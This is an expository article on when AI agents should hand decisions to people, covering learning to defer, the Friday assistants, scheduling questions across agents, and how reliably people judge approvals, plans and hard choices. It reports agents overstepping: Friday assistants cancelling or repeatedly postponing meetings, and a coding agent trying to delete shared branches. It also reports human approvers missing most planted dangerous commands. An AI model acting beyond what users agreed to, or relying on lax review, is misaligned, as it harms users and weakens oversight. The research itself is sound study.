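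People's reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces the person's fixed chance of being right with one that depends on the time, and adds a network that tracks the person's recent results. In the main test, simulated experts labelled sequences of 50 images, with accuracy that rose and fell as it had for three real annotators. The share of correct answers rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator whose accuracy changed most, and by 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points for the other two. The researchers also replayed the annotators' actual answers and found similar gains, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest could have been due to chance.

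Most of the improvement came from what the system had learned in training about how people's performance usually changes over time. Without the person's recent results, it lost at most 0.36 points. Those results became more useful when the person departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets feedback on the person's accuracy only from the cases it hands over. If it stops sending cases to someone who is tired, it cannot detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

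### Hard choices have no correct label

A developer training any of these systems needs examples with a correct label, the y in the loss. The degree cases have one because the regulations determine whether a qualification is equivalent. The committee's preference about interviews can also serve as a label once the members have stated it. But if the choice between the two finalists is hard, it has no correct answer. Neither the agent's mistakes nor the committee's can then be counted, so neither part of the loss has a value.

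A developer might use the committee's past appointments as labels. The committee would then be right by definition, so the system would hand over every appointment, including the easy ones. The developer could discourage this by penalizing each handover, but the system would then keep the choices it could predict well. If the committee found every such choice hard but always ended up appointing the researcher, the system could predict the result and would stop consulting the committee. If the developer instead used the majority's decision as the label and one member's opinion as the expert's answer, every dissent would count as an error.

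The agent therefore needs another reason to hand over the finalists. For example, different permissible weightings of research and teaching might produce different rankings. The agent still has to decide when to take up the committee's time and what to do while it waits.

### When the person may not reply in time

The basic form of learning to defer assumes that the person decides as soon as a case arrives. Planning for a person who may not reply goes back to Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). They built software assistants, each called Friday, for a research group at the University of Southern California. A Friday might tell the other attendees whether its user would make it to a meeting, or offer its user as a speaker.

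An early version of the Friday assistant asked its user what to do and decided for itself if it got no reply within five minutes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting this way. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Before the researchers introduced the time limit, the assistants had waited indefinitely for a reply while other people sat in the meeting room.

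Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance. For example, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D stands for a change of plan that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. The agent evaluates a strategy by considering how good each party's decision is likely to be, when a reply is likely to come, and how quickly the harm from waiting grows.

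Suppose the agent has to settle tomorrow's interview room. A decision by the committee's chair is worth 10 and the agent's own decision is worth 6. The chair replies within five minutes with probability 0.6, after a wait that costs 0.5 on average, and waiting the full five minutes costs 1. The strategy H(5)A is then worth

0.6 × (10 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (6 − 1) = 7.7,

compared with 6 for deciding at once. Now suppose that after five minutes the agent can pay 0.5 to extend the booking deadline, which stops the cost of waiting from growing and gives the chair another 0.6 chance of replying. If the agent decides only when that fails too, the strategy is worth

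0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 4.5) = 8.46.

The research group used the assistants for more than six months. Scerri and colleagues report that the planned strategies consistently led to sensible decisions about who should have control, and that an assistant often transferred control several times when a user failed to respond. Some users wanted certain decisions always to come to them, so the researchers added constraints that could forbid or require particular actions. A committee would need such a constraint for its finalists. Without one, any strategy that ends in A would let the agent make the appointment if the members took too long.

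### One person serving many agents

One person may oversee several agents at once. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that stop at the same time to ask a question. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is working on an online checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions go to the same person, and answering one delays the answer to the other.

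Some methods for learning to defer also allow for people's limited capacity. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets a minimum and maximum share of cases that a person receives. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for handing over a case depends on how busy the experts are. Wang and colleagues also consider what the agents can do in the meantime.

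In their model, an agent completes its task once it has the missing information and has finished the work that doesn't depend on it. In each period it can either search the records or do one unit of work, even after asking the person. If a search finds the answer first, the agent withdraws the question. The person has a fixed probability of being available in each period and answers at most one question at a time. Each period of delay carries a penalty, as does each search, question and answer. A withdrawn question still interrupts the person, but they don't spend time answering it.

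As in the licence example, each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the answer is on record, and each search has a 0.5 chance of finding it if it is. The first search then has a 0.30 chance of success, the second 0.21 if the first fails, and the third 0.14 if both fail.

An agent that has asked a person a question and has no other work should keep searching for the answer as long as the expected saving is greater than the penalty for a search. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for each answer the person gives, and 0.1 for each search, and the person is available half the time. A reply takes two periods on average, so a successful search avoids a total penalty of 3. After four failed searches, the next has a 4.3% chance of success and an expected saving of 0.13, so the agent should try again. After five, the expected saving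 is 0.07, which is less than the penalty for a search, so the agent should wait for the reply.

How soon the agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. With the same numbers, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

### Why an agent with other work may ask early

It might seem that an agent with plenty of other work can put off its question. Wang and colleagues show that it may do better to ask sooner. Suppose that an interruption also costs 1, and that one search is enough to show whether the answer is on record, with a 50% chance that it is. The expected total costs are:

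| Work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with work left can do that work while the person answers, but a search would use up that time. If the agent would otherwise be idle, it loses nothing by searching. The committee's agent, for example, should ask about the interview format before it compiles the finalists' publication lists. The person is then more likely to have to answer (75% rather than 50%), but asking first is still slightly better overall.

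The option to withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the agent with work left could not search after asking, it would search first, at a cost of 3.60. With withdrawal, it asks first, at 3.55. Faster completion and fewer searches reduce the total by 0.80, while extra interruptions and answers add 0.75. This small saving shows why the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time. Wang and colleagues recommend that interfaces let agents keep working and searching after they ask. The question format that Anthropic documents for Claude pauses the agent until the reply arrives, so it can do neither.

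### Which question to answer first

A developer might score each waiting question by its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone, and have the person answer the highest-scoring question first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal if it depends only on the agent's own task. In their example, three agents have no other work, and the person is always available.

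- Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the answer.
- Task B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply the answer.

Searches, questions and answers cost very little. The expected total costs depend on which question the person answers first:

| Waiting tasks | A first | B first | C first |
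|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A, because it is urgent and B can wait longer with little harm. When C is also waiting, the person should answer B and let A's agent search. That search will probably succeed, so the person can then go straight to C. If the person answered A first, both B and C would probably still need an answer. A and B are the same in both rows, so any score based on each task alone would rank them wrongly in one row.

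A central controller could find the best plan by considering every possible course of events, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy, which Wang and colleagues propose instead, solves the problem exactly for each single task and each pair. Let V(i) be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself, and V(i, j) the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one. The difference

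V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)

is the extra cost of sharing. The policy estimates the total cost of the remaining tasks by adding up the single costs and all these differences. In each period it chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

Suppose there are two tasks that only the person can complete, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay reduces the value of one task by 4 and the other by 1. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two more periods on average, so sharing the person's time reduces the total value by 2.

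The policy's estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack information. In the example with A, B and C, any answer leaves at most two such tasks, so the policy also chooses B. When every answer has to come from the person, the policy is within a factor of two of the optimal plan. When searches can still succeed, Wang and colleagues prove only a bound that someone has to check for each set of tasks, and checking it takes about as much computation as finding the optimal plan.

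### How well the policy works

The researchers tested the policy on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, small enough for them to compute the optimal cost:

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method, ignoring the cost of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
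| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The policy's costs averaged 18% to 31% lower than those of the three simple rules. Most of this improvement comes from weighing search, work and questions sensibly within each task, since the version that ignores sharing is already close to the optimum on average. Sharing matters more as the number of tasks grows, with the full policy's advantage over that version rising from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

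The policy also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how often the person is available. When the researchers underestimated availability by 0.2, the policy's cost rose to 0.74% above the optimum on average and about 10% above it in the worst case. The version that ignores sharing did slightly better, at 0.53% on average and about 6% in the worst case.

In a case study, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, each had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver on time, without knowing the delivery deadline. A script played the person they could ask. While they waited, the agents could extract the suppliers' quotes and calculate costs. A search gave an agent six documents, which might include the deadline along with outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases. The agents chose the right supplier in all 640 tasks, so the rules differed only in how well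 they coordinated the questions.

When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the policy cost the same as always asking. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were still expensive, it cost 11.2% less on average than either always asking or ignoring the cost of sharing. The savings varied widely between the ten sets of tasks, but the average was close to the 9.4% the model had predicted.

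The saving in that setting came from agents searching for answers when success could also shorten another agent's wait. A first search carried a penalty of 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. For an agent that had already asked and had no work left, success would avoid four periods of waiting, with a penalty of 1 each, and an answer with a penalty of 0.5. The expected benefit was 0.24 × 4.5, or 1.08, so an agent that considered only its own task would not search. But if another agent was also waiting for an answer that only the person could give, a successful search would save that agent four periods too. The expected benefit was then 0.24 × 8.5, or 2.04, so the agent should search. Under the policy, the agents together made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, while agents that ignored one another never searched and asked all four questions.

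Wang and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. An agent never acts on a guess it could correct later, and the person's answers are always right. The person's availability in one period is also unrelated to their availability in the next, whereas real people often answer several questions in one sitting. An agent that expected such a session would benefit from having its questions ready at the start.

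A hard choice that an agent has already recognised fits the model only as a task like C, because searching the records cannot settle it. The agent should ask without searching first and get on with other work. If all the waiting questions are of this kind and the agents have no work left, the best order starts with the questions where delay does the most harm. The choice between the finalists could then wait behind a long series of urgent but trivial questions, because the model has no term for how much a decision matters apart from the harm done by delaying it. The model also assumes one period for every answer, but a committee may need several meetings to choose between two finalists.

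## What people can judge reliably

An agent that has decided to ask still has to choose what kind of answer to request. The calculations so far took the quality of the answer as given, although a less reliable answer makes a question less worthwhile. The university committee's agent could request at least seven kinds of input:

| Input | What the agent might ask |
|---|---|
| Approval of one action | May I send this email to the unsuccessful candidates? |
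| Approval of a plan | I will check the references, draft an offer and then write to the other candidates. Shall I go ahead? |
| A choice between two options | Which finalist do you prefer? |
| A rating | How important is research to you, out of ten? |
| Numerical weights | What share of the decision should depend on research? |
| A rule or limit | Which emails may I send without asking? |
| Reasons | Why do you prefer this finalist? |

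Researchers can measure accuracy only when they know the right answer, for instance that a command would delete a company's data. The choice between the two finalists may have no right answer. For choices like that, researchers can still check whether people give the same answer twice, and whether two ways of asking the same question get the same answer.

### Approving one action

People are poor at screening commands one at a time, according to a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what was being measured.

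The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that Anthropic built for automatic command review blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so having both check every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

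In the earlier example of emailing the unsuccessful candidates, asking a perfect judge was worth 4 more than acting alone. Asking a judge who approved every good email but stopped only 13.6% of the bad ones would be worth about 0.5 more.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake had no consequences for them. Programmers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they misjudged the dangerous ones or hardly read any. The decline during a session could reflect fatigue, or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

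The study measured whether people recognise danger, but users also know what they asked the agent to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. In a test on 52 real actions that went further than users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who reads the prompt is better placed to judge that. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

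Anthropic published the tester study to justify replacing approval prompts with the classifier by default, but the gap is wide enough to be strong evidence that people who approve commands out of habit miss obvious dangers. It is much weaker evidence about people who check each command before approving it.

### Approving a plan or setting a rule

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval. Users refuse 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts for single actions. Anthropic suggests that users examine plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan had 16 steps, and users objected to each step as often as they refuse single actions, they would refuse 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%, of such plans. Users may also refuse a plan because it reminds them of something they forgot to mention, and changing a plan is easy before the work has begun.

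A refusal rate does not measure accuracy. If users should refuse 3% of commands and they do refuse 3%, they could be right every time or could be refusing the wrong ones. To find out whether people judge plans better than commands, researchers would have to plant mistakes in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts.

A rule can save people more effort than a plan, because it lets them answer a whole class of prompts in advance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

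Some of these users may have wanted to let the agent act freely, while others may have been thinking only of the harmless script in front of them. Similarly, a committee member who is tired of approving messages about interview times might tell the agent it can email candidates without asking, which would also let it send the rejections.

### Choosing between two options

Some of the best evidence on how consistently people make choices without a known right answer comes from hypothetical decisions about kidney transplants. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients'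 positions and the order of the details to make the repeats harder to notice.

On three of the repeated pairs, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided the participants, who gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards.

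Giving the same answer 86% of the time is less consistent than it sounds. If each answer is independent of the last, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. Only five of the 52 participants in the analysis were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. The researchers excluded another 30 people who answered fewer than half of the questions, and those people might have been even less consistent.

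Haste does not seem to explain the changes. For the pair described above, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give an answer that differed from their usual one, and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the changes either, since one of the easy pairs differed in as many respects as the divisive ones. Most of the changes were also not slips. After each answer, a window named the patient who was about to receive the kidney and let people go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of cases.

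The closeness of the choice was a better predictor of whether people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to details such as years gained and time on the waiting list, then used those weights to score both patients. People changed their answers more often when the scores were closer. On the divisive pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores and consistency was 0.54. People might waver because the choice is hard, because they think the patients are almost equal, or because they are unsure.

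Asking the same question again can help separate a settled view from a passing one. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views on kidney allocation repeatedly over time for this reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeats six kidney dilemmas twice in every session. Someone who gives two different answers in one session probably hasn't changed their values. A committee will not answer the same question 20 times, but its agent could ask again a day later, with the finalists in the opposite order.

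### Weights and ratings

If the agent knew how the committee weighs research against teaching, it could settle many choices without asking. It could infer these weights from past choices, but the results vary from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a participant's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two simple models of the same person disagreed on about 17% of pairs on average. Models trained on the answers of an imaginary person who always followed the same rules disagreed on about 11%. So most of the disagreement probably came from having only 60 answers per session, and the rest from changes in how people judged.

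An agent could also ask a matching question, in which a person fills in the number that would make two options equally good. The researcher scores 9 for research and 5 for teaching, and the teacher scores 5 and 9. Suppose the agent hides the teacher's 9 and asks what teaching score would make the finalists equal. A member who answers 8.5 thinks a lead of 3.5 points in teaching makes up for a lead of 4 points in research, which implies a weight on research of 3.5/7.5, or about 0.47. Since the teacher's real score is higher than 8.5, the answer also implies the member should prefer the teacher.

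The same member might still pick the researcher if the agent asked directly which finalist they prefer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues that compared direct choices with matching questions. Of 104 people who chose directly between two options, 48% chose a particular one. Of 170 people who answered a matching question, only 12% gave a number that favoured that option. The psychologists explain the difference by proposing that people give the more prominent criterion more influence when they choose than when they match. If research is the more prominent criterion in a university, matching questions would favour the teacher more often than direct questions would. The experiment does not show which method is closer to what people value.

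People's ratings of how important something is may not predict the trades they will make. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) found 71 people who considered a successful career as a lawyer neither better nor worse than one as an architect. They asked these people how many extra days of holiday would tip the choice, and the average answer was about nine. Participants also rated how important holidays were to them. These ratings had a correlation of only −0.07 with the number of days, though people who care more about holidays would be expected to need fewer.

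Messerli and Reuter take this as evidence that the two careers are roughly comparable. If the careers were incomparable, they argue, only the appeal of the holidays themselves could decide the choice, so the ratings should have predicted the number of days. But the result may also reflect a weakness of ratings, since one person's 8 out of 10 can be another's 5. With 71 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. Still, an agent that asks the members how important research is should not assume that their ratings show how much teaching they would give up for it.

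### Giving reasons

Giving reasons takes people more effort than clicking, and the reasons may not explain the choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI-written replies, a common way of collecting data to train language models. Each person judged 20 pairs and explained half of their choices on a separate page, which normally showed the reply they had picked. For four pairs, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice.

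People mentioned the switch only 9% of the time, and many justified the reply they had rejected. One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose a reply that linked the name to Venus, then saw the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 9% probably understates how often people noticed. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the explanation explicitly mentioned it, and some explanations fitted the original choice better than the reply on the screen. Overall, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, including nine who never objected during the task but described the switch in a later questionnaire. Participants also had no stake in the replies. In an earlier study of moral attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers. A committee member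 who has spent weeks on the applications would probably notice if the agent confused the two finalists, but might not notice a mistaken note about interview formats.

Goodman pointed out that people often construct preferences when asked. In experiments Wu cites, people who were led to believe they had chosen a particular face tended to choose it again, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. This complicates Chang's proposal that people should resolve hard choices by committing to an option, because a person can apparently acquire a preference just by believing they already expressed it, without committing to anything.

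Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose. The committee's agent could have each member write down what matters most for the post before it shows them the finalists. These criteria could then guide the choice, although Wu's experiment did not test whether stating them first makes answers more stable.

### How the question shapes the answer

An option's position can affect whether people choose it, even when all the options are identical. Wu recounts an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. An agent can vary the order, as both Wu and Boerstler et al. did. If a member's answer changes when the finalists swap places, the preference is weak.

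The wording of a comparison also affects whether people agree with it. *More is easier?* (Skylark, 2021) reports nine experiments with 5,643 people, who were more likely to agree with "A is more than B" than with "B is less than A", although the two statements are equivalent. The committee might therefore agree more readily with "the researcher has published more than the teacher" than with "the teacher has published less than the researcher".

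Earlier questions also affect how people answer later ones. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, asked people whether an option with a 5% discount was better than the same option at full price. When this was the only question, between 85% and 91% said it was, depending on whether the option was a drink, an event or a course of study. Among participants who had just said that the discounted option was neither better nor worse than a different one, only 21% to 59% said it was better than the same option at full price. Part of the gap may arise because this second group included only people who had already not been swayed by a discount.

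A displayed recommendation may also sway people. Every approval prompt contains one, the agent's proposal, so Anthropic's study cannot separate its influence from inattention. Researchers could separate the two by having some testers pick the next command from a list without knowing which one the agent favoured. They could measure the effect of a default by preselecting one answer for half of the participants.

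Time pressure may affect some judgements less than one might expect. When Boerstler and colleagues looked only at answers that took nine seconds or more, people were no more consistent than they were overall (92.1% against 93.1%). But participants set their own pace and may have spent longer on the pairs they found difficult, so the result does not show how consistent they would be with a three-second deadline.

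### Telling ties from hard choices

An agent could avoid some of these problems by letting people say they have no preference. That answer could mean that they see the options as equal, cannot rank them, or are unsure, and each calls for a different response.

As noted earlier, Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could reliably choose between such labels, but he also holds that people can identify hard choices when they face them. These claims can both be true if people respond differently to ties and hard choices without being able to name the difference.

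Messerli and Reuter's main experiments support this. Some people compared careers at two similar law firms, and others compared a career in law with one in art. Many said neither was better. When the researchers then added two extra days of holiday to one option, as in the small-improvement test, only 10% of those undecided between the law firms stayed undecided, compared with 79% of those undecided between law and art. The pattern was similar for leisure activities. Most people who had been undecided between two fitness clubs chose the one with a small added incentive, while 60% of those undecided between sport and an evening with friends stayed undecided.

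These figures overstate how many people faced a hard choice, because the test works only if people see the extra holidays as an improvement. Of the 33 people who stayed undecided between law and art, only 20 agreed that a legal career with the extra holidays was better than the same career without them. So just under half of the 42 people who had first said that neither career was better gave the full set of answers the test requires.

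The share of people who stayed undecided was often lower when they came up with the options themselves. Reuter and Messerli asked participants to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, then offered a 5% discount on one. After the discount, 38% were still undecided about drinks, 37% about events and 51% about courses. Many of the others had probably seen the original options as close to a tie, so an agent that treated every "neither is better" as a hard choice would often be wrong.

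Another objection is that people who stay undecided may not know which option is better. Messerli and Reuter find it implausible that so many people would still fail to recognise their own preference after one option was improved, but a small improvement may not resolve a large doubt. Their experiment with sport and friends makes it less likely that people lacked facts, since most people know what both involve, but they may still have been unsure what they wanted.

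### What an undecided option changes

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people do not have to choose. Two groups answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group had to name a patient, and the other could also choose to flip a coin. For each question, the researchers counted the answers for the more popular patient and for the less popular one:

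| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

If a coin flip meant that people considered the patients equal, those answers should have split evenly when people had to choose. The more popular patient would then have received about 77% of the answers in the group that had to choose, but received 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. Ignoring the coin flips also gives the wrong result, because the more popular patient received 89% of the remaining answers, compared with 83% when people had to choose.

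McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Many people who chose the coin therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient. They may have noticed the difference but thought it should not decide who gets a kidney. A forced choice would then record a preference they did not want anyone to act on.

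Leaving out an "undecided" option can change which side appears to be ahead. In a hypothetical vote that McElfresh and colleagues describe, X beats Y 10 to 6 when everyone has to choose. When voters can say they are undecided, Y leads 5 to 4 and seven people choose neither.

To find out why people flipped the coin, the researchers gave 40 comparisons to each member of a larger group and fitted several models to the answers. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, 29 were best described by a model in which people flip it when the patients seem too similar. Another 22 were best described by a model in which people flip it when both patients seem highly deserving. No one was best described by a model in which people are undecided unless one patient is better in every respect. That model is too strict because people can easily choose between options that each have some advantage, though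 it might have seemed the closest to a hard choice. The counts are rough because the researchers fitted the models to only 20 answers from each person.

A coin is a poor label for hard choices anyway, because people accept it about as often for hard choices as for ties. Reuter and Messerli asked whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to decide, and used the discount to separate ties from hard choices:

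| Choice | Accepted a coin toss in a tie | Accepted a coin toss in a hard choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 21 of 33 (64%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Two events | 18 of 24 (75%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Two courses of study | 14 of 25 (56%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |

The groups are small, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The importance of the choice had a clearer effect. When people compared two countries to live in, 75% accepted a coin toss for a stay of one year and 50% for a stay of 25 years. These answers do not refute Chang's claim that people should not toss a coin in a hard choice, since people may be willing to do something they should not do. But they mean that a committee member who rejects a coin toss between the finalists may simply consider the appointment important.

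Letting people select more than one option is another way to record that they have no strict preference. In Gerasimou's *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021), 138 people chose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most people's choices roughly fit a consistent ranking with at least one tie, and typically more than three. A forced choice would have hidden those ties. But someone who selects two options could mean that they are equally good or that they can't rank them.

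More specific labels might help. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) replaced the coin flip with answers such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". They tried these answers only on language models, so the experiment does not show whether people would use them correctly. The models rarely chose any of them.

An agent could also look at what people do next. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* mentions a proposal to treat options as incomparable if a person would pay a small price to postpone the choice. Someone who finds the options equal has no reason to pay, because waiting gains them nothing. Someone who is unsure might pay for time to find out more, and someone facing a hard choice might pay for time to think. The agent could then ask what they want to find out. If a committee member can name something, such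 as how the teacher performed in a previous job, the agent can look for that information. A committee may answer several such questions before making an appointment, but someone choosing between two drinks probably will not.

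## What the system should do with the answer

Suppose the committee's agent asks which finalist to recommend, and the members say they want the stronger teacher. The agent can now draft the offer. But if a strong researcher and a strong teacher compete again next year, what the agent should do will depend on what the members meant by this year's answer.

### Evidence or decision

The answer may be evidence of a preference the members already had, or it may be a decision that formed a new one. Wang calls the second case resolving a hard choice, and defines it as going from no preference to a preference through deliberation. Someone who tosses a coin ends up with an option but hasn't resolved the choice, because they still prefer neither.

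In the earlier example, any weight on research from 0.4 to 0.6 was permissible, and the teacher won only if the weight was below 0.5. If the person's choice of the teacher is evidence about the weight, the agent can narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose next year's researcher leads by 4 points in research and next year's teacher leads by 4.5 in teaching. The teacher then wins at any weight below 4.5/8.5, or about 0.53, so the agent would recommend the teacher without asking. With the original range, the choice would be hard and the agent would ask.

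If the answer was a decision, the agent needs to know which future choices it covers. If the members committed themselves to teaching as something the department should stand for, the agent should favour next year's teacher too, as in Chang's Parity Model. If they committed only to this particular teacher, whose plans for a new course they liked, the range is still 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent should ask again.

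Which of the two readings is right also affects how the agent should treat its earlier work. If the members already preferred teaching when the agent ranked a researcher first on last month's shortlist, the agent may have made a mistake and should tell them. But if they only decided today, their decision does not make that ranking wrong.

### The unreliability problem

An answer may also be neither evidence nor a decision. If Wang's traveller books Lisbon rather than Barcelona, they may have preferred it from the start, found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or started out undecided and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The booking is the same in all three cases, so a system that learns only from bookings cannot tell them apart. This ambiguity, which Wang calls the unreliability problem, matters because developers often train AI systems on people's choices to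 teach them what people value.

More data does not solve this problem. Suppose a thousand travellers find the two cities incommensurable and pick at random. About half will choose each city, and a model that gives every option a score will learn that the cities are equal. It will then wrongly predict that a slight discount on one would settle the choice. If a website lists Lisbon first and more people click on it for that reason, the model will learn a preference for Lisbon that nobody has.

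Wang considers a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to align AI systems with the norms of their role instead of with preferences. He replies that such norms can conflict in the same way. A good hiring assistant should care about both research and teaching, but that standard does not determine how to weigh them.

An agent that can talk to people has an advantage over a model trained on past choices, because it can ask them what to do next time. For example, it might ask the committee, "If a similar pair applies next year, should I recommend the teacher or ask you again?" The members can answer without knowing what incommensurability is, and someone who clicked on a name arbitrarily has good reason to choose to be asked again.

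### Four ways to reuse an answer

The agent can apply the answer once, store it as a rule with a stated scope, adjust its weights, or ask again next time. Each carries different risks:

| Use of the answer | If the scope is too wide | If the committee changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Apply it once | The error affects only the current round | This matters only until the offer goes out |
| Store a rule | "Prefer the stronger teacher" also decides a research fellowship | The agent follows the old rule until someone corrects it |
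| Adjust the weights | Every later comparison shifts, including ones nobody discussed | The agent cannot undo the change unless it kept the original answers |
| Ask again | A question that covers several posts at once can hide differences between them | The agent learns the new view, but each question takes time |

Applying an answer only once makes more sense when it settles a hard choice than when it reveals a wish the person hadn't stated. Members who always want interviews in person, for example, should not have to say so every year. Adjusting the weights is the riskiest option, because a weight doesn't specify which choices it applies to. An agent that replaced its range of weights with a single weight of 0.45 would never again treat a choice between a researcher and a teacher as hard.

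Language models often apply stored preferences too widely. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models profiles of fictional users with preferences such as a humorous tone or emojis, then had the models write formal messages to tax officials, lawyers and banks. The models applied preferences they should have left out in 38% to 86% of cases. One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Every model could recall the preferences perfectly, so the errors came from misjudging when to use them.

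Telling models to use only suitable preferences helped some much more than others. It cut the error rate from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro but only from 61% to 41% for DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models have since replaced both. The task is harder when several preferences are stored at once, and *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that models trailed people by about 40% in judging which preferences applied.

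According to *Decision Context* (2026), an agent that retrieves a rule in a case the rule does not fit can do worse than an agent with no memory. The paper recommends learning only from failures and corrections. By that standard, the agent would not write a rule about teachers until the committee had corrected one of its recommendations.

People also change their minds, sometimes because their circumstances change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency.

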